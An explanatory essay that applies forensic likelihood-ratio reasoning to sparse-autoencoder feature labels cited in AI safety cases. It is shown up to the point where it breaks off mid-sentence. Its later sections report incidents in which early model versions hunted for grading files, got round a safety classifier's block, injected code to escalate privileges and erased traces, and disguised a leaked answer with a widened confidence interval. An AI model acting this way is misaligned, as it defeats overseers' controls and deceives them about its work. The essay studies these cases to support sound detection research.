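# How much evidential weight a matching feature label should carry in a safety case

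## What is a feature label, and why would a safety case cite one?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to predict the next token. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the activations represent. One of their standard tools splits activations into components called features, and a second step gives each feature a label of a few English words, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "errors in code" or "deception". AI developers now cite labelled features when they explain why a model misbehaved or argue that it is safe to release, so how much a label can prove has become a practical question.

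### From activity to features

A single neuron, one number in the list, is a poor place to look for meaning because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so the concepts share neurons. On this account, a concept corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly. Barez and colleagues treat all this as hypothesis, and they list representations that no single direction captures.

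A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such directions. Its first part, the encoder, takes the activations at one point in the model, a vector $x$, and computes from them one number $f_i(x)$ for each feature in a large dictionary. The number is zero or positive. The second part, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector as a sum:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

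Here $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts both parts so as to make this quantity small:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each feature in proportion to how active it is, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the network learns to rebuild each vector from a few features and leave the rest at zero. A feature fires, or is active, on a token when its value there is above zero.

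Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, showed that the method works on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries, of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. The rest belongs to no feature, so it cannot be labelled. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

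Neither term in the training formula refers to meaning, so training yields only numbered directions. A person or another program had to find out afterwards that feature 268,551 of the smallest dictionary fires on talk of secrecy.

### How a feature gets its label

When there are millions of features, researchers use a language model to label them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open, three-step version of this procedure, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

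Paulo and colleagues passed 10 million tokens of general text through the model and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they took 40 short passages on which it had fired, marked the tokens responsible, and asked a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, what the passages had in common. One feature fired on phrases such as "will return", "quickly circle back" and "forced to retreat". Llama labelled it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return or reversal. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features this way costs $200. A developer can afford to label a whole dictionary of features at that price, but nobody will read most of the labels.

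The third step scores the label. A language model receives only the label and predicts where the feature fires. In the oldest version, simulation scoring, it predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Paulo and colleagues prefer to treat a label as a yes-or-no test, because any one feature is inactive on more than 99.99% of passages and a good label should distinguish those passages from the rest. For their "detection" score, the model judges which whole passages activate the feature, and for their "fuzzing" score, it judges whether the right tokens are marked. A label that describes the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

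The method has changed little since then. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model describe each feature in at most 20 words, based on 10 documents. They then tested each description on 50 documents and discarded every feature whose description scored below a threshold.

The choice of passages affects how a label is worded. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from the passages that activate a feature most strongly tend to be specific but miss much of what the feature does when it activates more weakly. Labels written from passages across the whole range of activation strengths can be too broad to be informative. A reader who sees the label "deception" in a report cannot tell from the word which procedure produced it.

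A score of this kind measures the fit between a label and the text on which a feature fires. Templeton and colleagues examined that fit more closely for four hand-picked features by having Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations of each on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations fitted the labels well, but weak ones fitted less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, responded faintly to other San Francisco landmarks. It was harder to test whether a feature fires whenever its concept is present, because that requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. For the bridge, they tried the opening sentence of its Wikipedia article in several languages, and the feature fired each time. There is no such easy check for deception, and they expected the problem to be worse for more abstract features.

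What a feature does is a separate question from what activates it. Researchers test what it does by steering, which means forcing the feature up or down and watching the model's behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. With the secrecy feature at five times its maximum, Claude planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something whose activation must both predict a concept and bear causally on it. A high label score is evidence only for the first requirement.

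Templeton and colleagues say they used labels as a kind of "variable name" while searching their dictionaries. Naming a variable `total` helps the next reader, but the programming language doesn't force the variable to hold a total. A label can be wrong in the same way. It can also be right but far from unique. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features included one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate" and one for the word in the names of particular bridges.

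### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They have since spread to carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building. Most AI writers borrow their definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, by way of bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI made safety cases for advanced AI a research programme in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety policies. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses what it describes as the first safety case from a leading developer to address misalignment, meaning a model pursuing ends its makers did not intend. That safety case concerned Claude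 Opus 4, took six months, and ran to 60 pages.

A safety case would cite feature labels mostly because good behaviour under test is ambiguous. A model may behave well because it is safe or because it has detected that it is being tested. More tests of the same sort will not distinguish the two, but evidence from inside the model might. Templeton and colleagues hope that interpretability could test whether a model that looks safe in training will stay safe in use, and they explicitly mention safety cases. For this to work, they say, the analysis must still hold on inputs unlike those that produced the features.

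A safety case can treat a matching label as evidence against the model and the absence of matches as evidence in its favour. One early proposal does both. In 2024 Roger Grosse published three sketches of possible safety cases on an Anthropic blog, one of them based on interpretability. According to *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a forum post about them, they were not an official plan, and Grosse himself judged that none fully succeeded. The interpretability sketch identifies "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. If these "activate more than a handful of times in deployment", as quoted in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. Otherwise, the model stays in service.

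Goldowsky-Dill saw a difficulty with this, because labelling a feature requires passages on which it fires. A feature of high concern should rarely fire on ordinary output, so the features the argument most depends on have the fewest examples to label them from.

A feature's silence also raises a more general worry about treating a failed search for danger as evidence of safety. Published arguments already rely partly on such evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview takes further reassurance from a limited amount of interpretability work on recent models. AISI holds that a failed search earns trust only with a positive argument that the search was reliable. Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI safety cases tend to call a system safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it on release, whereas an aircraft is safe because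 of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with test flights as additional evidence. This seems a fair description of much current practice, though it does not make a failed search worthless. How much a silent deception feature should count depends on how likely it was to fire if there had been deception to find.

### Two things called a match

"We found a deception feature" can mean either that the dictionary contains a feature labeled "deception" or that this feature fired at a particular moment, and these are very different claims.

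We should expect the dictionary to contain a feature for deception whether the model is honest or dishonest. Human writing contains many accounts of lies and betrayal, and a model trained on a large share of it needs the concept of a lie to summarise a novel or explain what fraud is. Templeton and colleagues found features for treacherous turns, biding one's time and secrecy in a model that was then on general release, and they warned against reading much into it. They point out that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are separate things. The contents of a dictionary are evidence of little beyond the first.

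Firing is more informative because the feature is active in some transcripts and inactive in others, so it could in principle separate the deceptive ones from the rest. Templeton and colleagues call the question of when such features activate the more interesting one. For a safety case, then, a match is a feature whose label names the concept at issue and which is active on the text under examination. A match still falls well short of proof. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet harmless questions about itself, such as how it was feeling, one of the features that activated had a label about AI escaping human control and threatening humanity. They did not see this as a sign of malice, since a model may well use such a feature when explaining that it is harmless.

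Whether a feature counts as having fired in a long transcript depends partly on convention, because the transcript may contain many thousands of tokens, each with a different activation. When Anthropic monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview, it took each chosen feature's highest activation anywhere in a transcript and flagged the transcript if that value reached the top 1% relative to a comparison set. A lower threshold would have flagged more transcripts from the same model.

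In a hypothetical example, a team reviews 1,000,000 transcripts of its model working as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In one transcript, a feature labelled "concealed or deceptive actions" fires, and the team wants to know whether the model was deceiving anyone. The label is based on one in the system card Anthropic published with Mythos Preview in April 2026, where the feature fired as an early version of that model wrote the line of configuration that activated an exploit.

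Courts face the same problem when an expert testifies, for example, that a shoeprint from the scene fits the same description as the defendant's shoe. The testimony is worth little until the court learns how many other people's shoes fit that description. The team faces this problem in two ways. Other features may have the same label, which is the subject of *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), and some of the other 999,999 transcripts may activate the same feature for harmless reasons.

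## How does a likelihood ratio measure the strength of evidence?

The likelihood ratio (LR) measures the strength of evidence, such as a matching shoeprint, by dividing the probability of that evidence if one proposition is true by its probability if a rival proposition is true. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) introduces it with two urns. The first holds 99 red balls and one green, the second holds 99 green and one red, and somebody draws a red ball from one of them. The probability of drawing red is 0.99 from the first urn and 0.01 from the second, so the LR for the first urn against the second is 99. An LR of 1 would favour neither urn, and an LR below 1 would favour the second.

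### The odds form of Bayes' theorem

The odds that the red ball came from the first urn depend on how the person chose an urn as well as on the LR of 99. If they tossed a coin, the odds are 99 to 1. If they reach for the second urn 99 times in 100, the odds are even.

The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Write $H_1$ and $H_2$ for the two propositions and $E$ for the evidence. Then

$$P(H_1 \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)\,P(H_1)}{P(E)}, \qquad P(H_2 \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_2)\,P(H_2)}{P(E)}$$

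Dividing the first equation by the second removes $P(E)$, which is usually the hardest term to estimate:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The posterior odds, on the left, equal the LR times the prior odds, which are the odds before anyone looked at the evidence.

In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, Turing (2015) reached the same rule by counting cases. He wrote the paper during the Second World War, but it appeared in typeset form only in 2015. He supposes that one man in five dies of heart failure, and that two in three of those men die in bed, compared with one in four of the others. Of 60 dead men, 12 died of heart failure, 8 of them in bed. Of the other 48, 12 died in bed. If we know only that a man died in bed, the odds on heart failure are therefore 8 to 12, or 2 to 3. Multiplying the prior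 odds of 1 to 4 by the LR, which is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or about 2.7, gives the same result. Dying in bed is evidence for heart failure, but a man who died in bed probably died of something else.

The formula also allows a division of labour in which the judge or jury provides the prior odds, the expert provides the LR, and the court multiplies the two. According to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025), the statistician Dennis Lindley laid the groundwork for this in 1977, though whether courts should receive a number at all is still in dispute. The expert doesn't need to know the prior odds because, as *Strength of forensic evidence for composite hypotheses* (2018) points out, the LR in simple cases does not depend on them. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good could think of nothing that bears on the weight of evidence except its probability given guilt and its probability given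 innocence. If the same holds for labelled features, interpretability researchers can work out how strong the evidence from a match is without first knowing how often models deceive.

### What a DNA match is worth

Forensic scientists have worked out likelihood ratios most fully for DNA. A laboratory measures the lengths of certain repeating sequences at fixed places, called loci, rather than reading a suspect's whole genome. Laboratories in England and Wales examine 16 loci. A person has two variants, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent.

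Suppose that a trace comes from one person, that the laboratory obtains a complete profile from it, and that the suspect's profile agrees at every locus. The prosecution's proposition is that the suspect left the trace. The usual rival is that some unknown, unrelated person did. If the suspect left it, a match is what we should expect, and the UK Forensic Science Regulator's *The use of allele frequency databases to assign a likelihood ratio* (2026) sets its probability at 1. If someone else left it, the probability of the match is the random match probability, the chance that an unrelated person would have the same profile. The LR is therefore

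$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{1}{\text{random match probability}}$$

Laboratories calculate the random match probability from allele frequencies, because a full profile is far too rare for them to estimate it by testing people until a second match turns up. If two different alleles have frequencies $p$ and $q$ in a population, a random member carries one of each with probability $2pq$. With frequencies of 0.1 and 0.2, this comes to 0.04, so a match at that locus alone has an LR of 25. Six such loci, if they are independent, give a combined LR of $25^6$, or about 244 million. A full profile has a far higher LR, and the regulator recommends reporting any LR above a billion as "at least one billion".

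Allele frequencies are estimated from a sample of a reference population, the set of possible innocent sources against which the rarity of the match is measured. Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, describes the LR as contrasting similarity (how well the trace fits the suspect) with typicality (how ordinary such a trace would be among other possible sources). A poor choice of reference population can make a common trace look rare. The regulator's guidance uses frequencies from the suspect's own population group and adds an allowance for shared ancestry, which raises the match probability and so tends to err in the defendant's favour.

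Balding (2010), in *Interpretation of DNA evidence*, objects to the idea of a "random man" drawn from a population. He observes that lawyers can argue endlessly over which population to use, and that narrowing it always helps the defendant, until it contains only the defendant. He prefers to ask, for each person who might have left the trace, how probable the match would be if that person had left it.

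### The suspect's brother

Now suppose the defence answers that the suspect's brother left the trace. Brothers share much of their DNA because they inherit it from the same parents. *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives* (Laurent, Burgers and colleagues, 2026) cites approximate match probabilities of one in a trillion for unrelated people, one in 100 million for a parent and child, and one in 100,000 for full siblings. The same laboratory result therefore has an LR of a trillion if the alternative source is an unrelated person, but 100,000 if it is a full brother. The weight of a match depends on which two propositions are compared.

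Changing the rival hypothesis can even reverse which side the evidence favours. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* describes an exercise with traces that mixed the DNA of three people. The exercise simulated 100 siblings of a man and tested each in his place. When the rival was "an unknown person", most of the siblings had a likelihood ratio (LR) below 1, but two had LRs of around a million, which a jury would probably find overwhelming. When the rival was "a sibling of this man", both of those LRs fell below 1, so the same DNA favoured the rival.

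The possibility that a suspect's brother left the trace can weaken the evidence even if the defence doesn't name him. In *Must the random man be unrelated?*, Milot, Baechler and Crispino (2020) distinguish the claim that the brother left the trace from the claim that someone other than the suspect, possibly the brother, left it. The second claim covers many people, so its match probability is an average over all of them. Balding uses round figures for the probability of a match, one in 100 for a brother and one in a million for an unrelated man. If each man is equally suspect before the match is considered, one brother adds as much doubt as 10,000 unrelated men.

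There may also be a rival explanation that nobody has thought of. Turing imagined three intercepted messages, each with V as its 17th letter and G as its 18th. This pattern is certain if a rule of the cipher fixes those letters, but if the letters are random, each message has one chance in 676 of showing the pair. The LR for the rule is therefore $676^3$, or about 309 million. Turing guessed a prior of one in five million for the rule, which this LR raises to odds of about 60 to 1 in favour. He then called his argument partly fallacious. In a simple substitution cipher, for example, VG might stand for a common pair of letters such as TH, which would make the repetition much less surprising. He wrote that the possibilities are endless and that one must always allow for theories not yet suggested.

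### From 90 to 1.8

In the running example, a feature labelled "concealed or deceptive actions" fired in one of the team's million transcripts. Suppose that this feature fires in 90% of transcripts in which the model is deceiving someone and in 1% of transcripts of ordinary work, such as fixing code or sorting files. These rates, and all the others in the example, are invented for illustration. With a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01,

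$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{0.9}{0.01} = 90$$

If the team thought beforehand that deception and ordinary work were equally likely, the posterior odds of deception are 90 to 1, a probability of 90/91, or about 98.9%. Deception is presumably much rarer than that prior assumes, but the likelihood ratio would be 90 at any prior.

Suppose, however, that the user had asked the model to summarise a fraud trial or to check an email for signs of a scam. The serious rival is then that the model was reading or writing about deception without deceiving anyone, and a feature with this label might well fire in half of such transcripts. The LR becomes

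$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{0.9}{0.5} = 1.8$$

If the team starts at even odds, this raises the odds to 9 to 5, a probability of about 64%. The feature, the transcript and the activation are the same as before. Harmless text about deception has the same role here as the brother, because it resembles the suspect in the trait that the test measures.

Sometimes the team can choose between the two numbers by reading the transcript. If the task was to sort files and nobody mentioned a lie, ordinary work may be a fair rival. If the task was about fraud, 90 is the wrong number, however carefully somebody measured it. Often, though, the rival will simply be "the model was not deceiving anyone", which covers both cases. The false-alarm rate is then an average. If a share $w$ of harmless transcripts concerns deception and the rest are ordinary work, the rate is

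$$0.01\,(1-w) + 0.5\,w$$

If one in 50 harmless transcripts concerns deception, the false-alarm rate is about 0.02 and the LR is about 45. If one in ten does, the LR is about 15. A developer who measured false alarms on coding tasks and used the result to interpret a match in a general chat service would be using the wrong reference population, like a laboratory that took its allele frequencies from the wrong country.

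The share $w$ is itself a prior probability, though it concerns kinds of harmless work rather than guilt. Lindley's division of labour therefore doesn't fully separate the expert's likelihood ratios from the court's probabilities. Balding thinks it is almost impossible in practice to keep them apart, and a safety team has the same problem when it has to guess what its model's users mostly talk about. The team can at least publish the LR for each rival explanation separately and let readers choose how to weight them.

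The numerator of 1 in the DNA ratio comes from biology because, barring error, a person's own DNA has that person's profile. No comparable theory requires a deception feature to fire when a model deceives, so the 0.9 has to be measured on transcripts in which the model is known to be deceiving, and the 0.01 on transcripts in which it is known not to be. Vergeer calls the forensic version of this approach score-based: the examiner reduces the comparison to a single number and learns from known cases how much weight each value carries. The label does not enter the calculation, so a feature labelled "semicolons" with the same two rates would also have an LR of 90. The word "deception" only gives researchers a reason to test the feature, and perhaps some expectation of what they will find.

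### Adding up evidence

If a second piece of evidence arrives, its LR multiplies the odds again. Turing had to combine thousands of such factors, so he took logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. His unit was the deciban:

$$\text{weight in decibans} = 10 \log_{10} \mathrm{LR}$$

An LR of 10 equals 10 decibans, an LR of 100 equals 20, and an LR of 1 equals zero. Evidence for the rival has a negative weight. Good (1979) recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* that the unit's name comes from Banbury, where a printer produced the codebreakers' worksheets. Good, who was Turing's statistical assistant in 1941, thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that people can feel. An LR of 90 is 19.5 decibans, while an LR of 1.8 is only 2.6.

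Turing continued the example of the man who died in bed, a fact that gave 4.3 decibans of evidence for heart failure. The man's father had died of heart failure, which added 3.8 decibans on Turing's invented figures, and the man's bedroom was on the ground floor, which added 10, for a total of 18.1. The prior odds of 1 to 4 count as minus 6 decibans, which leaves 12.1, or odds of about 16 to 1 that the man died of heart failure.

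The sum is right only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each of the two propositions. Among men who died of heart failure, a ground-floor bedroom must make death in bed neither more nor less likely, and the same must hold among the other men. Whether the evidence is independent can also depend on the rival proposition. Geneticists check pairs of loci for independence, including two on the same arm of chromosome 12 that many testing kits use. The regulator's guidance reports no detectable association between these two in the general population, so laboratories may multiply the LRs for the two loci when the rival is an unrelated person, but it warns that this may not hold when relatives are involved.

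This matters a good deal for features. Suppose the team finds a second deception feature with the same rates as the first, and both fire in the transcript. If the second fires exactly when the first does, it adds nothing, and the LR stays at 90. Suppose instead that the two are independent within each kind of transcript: deceptive, ordinary, or harmless but about deception. Against ordinary work, the LRs multiply to 8,100. Against the mixed rival, with one harmless transcript in 50 about deception, each feature alone has an LR of about 45, and multiplying these gives about 2,070. The correct calculation works out how often both fire in harmless transcripts:

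$$0.98 \times 0.01^2 + 0.02 \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.0051$$

Both features fire in $0.9^2$, or 81%, of deceptive transcripts, so their combined LR is about 159. Multiplying their separate LRs overstated it by a factor of thirteen, because the first firing had already made it likely that the transcript was about deception, where a second firing is likely too. Good noted that weights generally add this simply only when neither proposition is a mixture, and "not deceiving" is always a mixture.

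### Firing and strength of firing

So far the evidence has been only that the feature fired. The team also knows how strongly it fired, and including that changes the LR. Templeton and colleagues found that labels fitted strong activations better than weak ones, so the change could be large. The table splits the invented rates into weak and strong firing.

| Activation | Deceiving | Ordinary work | Harmless, about deception | LR against ordinary work | LR against harmless text about deception |
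|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.30 | 0.009 | 0.35 | 33 | 0.86 |
| Strong | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 600 | 4 |
| Either | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 90 | 1.8 |

The likelihood ratio of 90 combines a ratio of 33 for weak firing with one of 600 for strong firing. A team that reported only that the feature fired would therefore understate its evidence against ordinary work if the firing was strong and overstate it if the firing was weak. Against the other rival hypothesis, weak firing is slight evidence of innocence.

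Medical statisticians make the same distinction for blood tests, using one curve for the distribution of results in sick people and another for healthy people. The LR for a result known only to be above the cut-off compares the areas under the two curves beyond the cut-off, as *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* explains. The LR for an exact result compares the heights of the curves at that result. Fierz (2018), in *Likelihood ratios of quantitative laboratory results in medical diagnosis*, recommends an LR for each exact result where possible. DNA laboratories have also moved towards using more detailed measurements. The Royal Society's *Forensic DNA analysis* (2025), a primer for judges, explains that the simplest software ignores the heights of the peaks in a DNA profile, whereas newer programs use them and often, though not always, produce stronger LRs for people who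 did contribute DNA.

The LR depends on the hit rate as well as on how rare a match is among harmless transcripts. Suppose a developer flags a transcript when a feature's activation reaches the top 1% of a comparison set. If that set is harmless, the false-alarm rate is about 0.01, but a threshold that high may miss most deception. If only 5% of deceptive transcripts reach it, the LR is 5. In a dice example from Good, a fair die would produce as many sixes as were observed only about once in 1,670 trials, but the LR in favour of a die loaded to show a six one time in three was only about 100.

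Using exact activation strengths also requires more data, because a very strong activation may never have occurred in the harmless comparison set, and a false-alarm rate of zero would make the LR infinite. Forensic geneticists face the same problem when a suspect has an allele missing from the database. One remedy the regulator accepts is to give such an allele a minimum frequency of five divided by the number of alleles sampled. By the same rule, an activation stronger than any in 1,000 harmless transcripts would have a false-alarm rate of 0.005, so its LR could not exceed 200.

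## What is a matching label evidence of: a concept, an act or a disposition?

When a feature labelled "concealed or deceptive actions" fires, a developer might take it as evidence that the model was representing the concept of deception, that it was deceiving someone, or that it tends to deceive. Each claim has different alternative explanations, so the match has a different likelihood ratio for each. A match can leave little doubt that the model was representing deception and still be almost no evidence that it tends to deceive. Forensic scientists have a standard way of separating such claims.

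### The hierarchy of propositions

In 1998 the forensic scientists Cook, Evett and colleagues sorted the propositions that courts consider into levels, a scheme called the hierarchy of propositions. As *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* explains, a source-level proposition concerns where material came from, such as that blood at the scene came from the defendant. An activity-level proposition concerns what somebody did, such as that the defendant hit the victim. An offence-level proposition is that the defendant is guilty. Both propositions in a likelihood ratio (LR) must be at the same level.

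Strong evidence about the source of a trace can be weak evidence about the activity that left it. *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions* gives the example of a knife from a stabbing with your DNA on its handle. The prosecution argues that you stabbed the victim, and the defence replies that you shook hands with the person who did. Your DNA would be on the handle in either case, so a likelihood ratio of a billion in favour of the DNA being yours does little to settle the dispute. An expert would need other data to settle it, such as how often a handshake transfers DNA to a knife. *Evaluation of Forensic DNA Traces When Propositions of Interest Relate to Activities* likewise explains that questions about the source require little more than the rarity of the profile, for which good models and software exist, while questions about activities require further quantities.

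*Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* names two quantities that matter when the proposition is that the suspect committed the crime. One is relevance, the probability that the offender left the trace at all. The other is the probability that the suspect left it for innocent reasons. A simplified calculation shows how much they can matter. Suppose there was one offender and one trace. Let $r$ be the relevance and $m$ the random match probability. Let $a$ be the probability that an innocent suspect left the trace, given that the offender did not. Then

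$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{r + (1-r)\,m}{r\,m + (1-r)\,[a + (1-a)\,m]}$$

If $m$ is one in a billion, $r$ is 0.8 and $a$ is 0.05, the LR for guilt is about 0.8/(0.2 × 0.05), or 80. Making the test a thousand times more discriminating would leave the LR at about 80, because coincidence is no longer the main source of doubt.

A DNA match is sometimes almost as strong evidence of an act as it is of the DNA's source. *The impact of commercialization on the evaluation of DNA evidence* describes a case in which semen recovered from a rape complainant within hours matched a man who said he had never met her. The defence accepted that somebody had raped her. Because the man's account left no innocent explanation for the semen, strong evidence that it was his was also strong evidence that he had raped her.

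Forensic scientists normally don't address the top level. According to *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, they offer no opinion on guilt, which is for the court to decide. Even proof of an activity may not establish an offence. The University of Dundee's *Activity level propositions* gives the example of a kick, which may have been lawful. A developer that writes its own safety case does both jobs, examining the features and judging what sort of model it has.

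### The same levels for a model

Claims about a model fall into similar levels, each with its own rivals.

| Forensic question | Claim about the model | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Source: whose DNA is it? | It was representing the concept of deception | The feature responds to something else |
| Activity: how did the DNA get there? | It was deceiving someone | It was reading about deception, playing a part, or considering deception and declining |
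| Offence: is the defendant guilty? | It is disposed to deceive | The act was a rare lapse, or came from a version no longer in use |

The parallel is loosest in the bottom row, because an offence is one event, whereas a disposition is a pattern across many, closer to what lawyers call character. Intent also enters at a different stage. A court can ask whether a man kicked someone before it considers his intent, but it is hard to say whether a model deceived anyone without asking what it was trying to do. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* advises scientists not to force every issue into a level and to state the issue in words instead, which is sensible here too.

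A feature that detects a concept perfectly may still provide no evidence of the act when the alternative is harmless text about that concept. Suppose a feature fires whenever the model represents deception, and only then. Suppose also that the model represents deception whenever it deceives someone or handles harmless text about deception, but never in ordinary work. If one harmless transcript in 50 is about deception, as in the running example, the LR for an act of deception is 1/0.02, or 50, against harmless transcripts overall. Against harmless transcripts about deception, it is 1, because the feature always fires on both. The less reliable feature in the running example had an LR of 1.8 for that comparison because it fired on 90% of deceptive transcripts but only half of the harmless ones about deception.

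Honest and dishonest models should both have a deception feature, so finding one has a likelihood ratio (LR) near 1 as evidence of a disposition to deceive. If 99% of models disposed to deceive have such a feature and 98% of other models do too, the LR is 1.01. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists one labelled "references to lies and deception" in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model too weak to carry out a complex deception. It also lists one in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was not trained as an assistant. The GPT-2 feature raises the probability of both "lies" and "utenant", the end of "lieutenant", so it may partly track the letters "lie".

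In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define the act of strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another entity to achieve some outcome. They compare it with simpler behaviour in animals, such as a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden when its owner lets it out to relieve itself. The owner had a false belief, but the dog may have learnt only that whining opens the door. One test is to make the owner visibly sceptical. If the dog keeps whining in the same way, it is probably not tracking what the owner believes.

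Smith and colleagues' closest parallel in AI is a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learnt to describe other applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't detect. It may have planned to hide its bias, or it may have acquired a reflex of using harsher wording without any deeper awareness of why. Smith and colleagues expect it was a reflex because the task was so narrow, but they think only further investigation could show which explanation is right.

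Smith and colleagues discuss two more alternative explanations for apparent deception. A model that plays a dishonest character may be following instructions, with no intention of misleading anyone. A prompt may also change what the model believes, in which case an apparent lie is sincere. A deception feature could easily fire during role-play, and perhaps in the other cases as well. They regard actions that contradict a speaker's stated beliefs as the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent. There are few chances to observe such actions in models that only talk, but more in models that act as agents.

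### Incidents from Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes several such agents, all early versions of the model, and the features that were active as they misbehaved.

In one training episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired as the model issued commands to search the file system for anything related to the scoring of its task. The model eventually found files that specified the grading criteria. Anthropic had discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, so the most obvious innocent explanations are unlikely. The commands show that the model was looking for the criteria. But searching for a file doesn't mislead anyone, and the account of the episode mentions no false statement. The match supports a claim about the concept, but only loosely, because "snooping" would describe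 the behaviour better than "manipulation".

A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired in an even more innocent setting. The model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead, which was a valid solution. Anthropic still worried that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral ones.

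The permissions case is harder to interpret. A safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script, and the model acknowledged that the block was appropriate. It then planned to work around the block by omitting the flag, leaving a place where an environment variable could insert it, and writing a comment asking the user to add it at launch. As the model wrote this plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired, although the text mentioned none of them. Someone who knew only the labels would conclude that the model was hiding something.

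Anthropic also had the output of an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe another model's activations in sentences. When the classifier first blocked the flag, the verbalizer's descriptions included "the task legitimately requires this exact pattern". Anthropic infers that the features tracked the circumvention of a check but not a belief that circumvention was wrong. The comment supports this inference, because in it the model plainly disclosed the flag to the user. If the model was trying to deceive anything, it was the classifier, which blocked the workaround too. The model then wrote a clean script. The labels are evidence that the model represented secrecy, and the workaround is evidence that it tried to get round a control, but it remains unclear whether it attempted a deception.

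Anthropic makes a stronger claim in its opening summary. It groups what appears to be the same episode with two others and takes the active features to indicate that these early versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". The detailed analysis about sixty pages later supports this conclusion much better for the other two episodes than for this one.

In one of those two, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to edit. It found a way to inject code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model was not supposed to have, and it called the approach "sneaky". It designed the exploit to disable itself after running and added a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, a reason Anthropic accepts as technically plausible. As the model ran the cleanup commands, the "strategic manipulation" feature fired and the verbalizer described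 a "cleanup to avoid detection". The feature for concealed or deceptive actions, on which the running example is based, fired on the line that activated the exploit.

The transcript already shows that the model broke a rule, so the remaining question is why it erased the traces. It may have been concealing the exploit, or it may have been tidying up for the reason it gave. A concealment feature might well fire in the second case too, since people who write about exploits often write about avoiding detection. The match therefore favours concealment, but by less than the feature's rarity in ordinary transcripts would suggest. The word "sneaky" and the self-erasing design are probably at least as strong evidence.

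In the other case, which is the clearest, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but one of its queries was too broad and returned the answer to its task. It submitted the leaked number without disclosing where it came from. It also widened the confidence interval around the number, writing in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion fired as it did so. This was an act of deception, because the model reported uncertainty it did not have to make itself look honest.

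The features, however, add little to that conclusion. Their weight depends on what the reader already knows from the text $T$ of the transcript:

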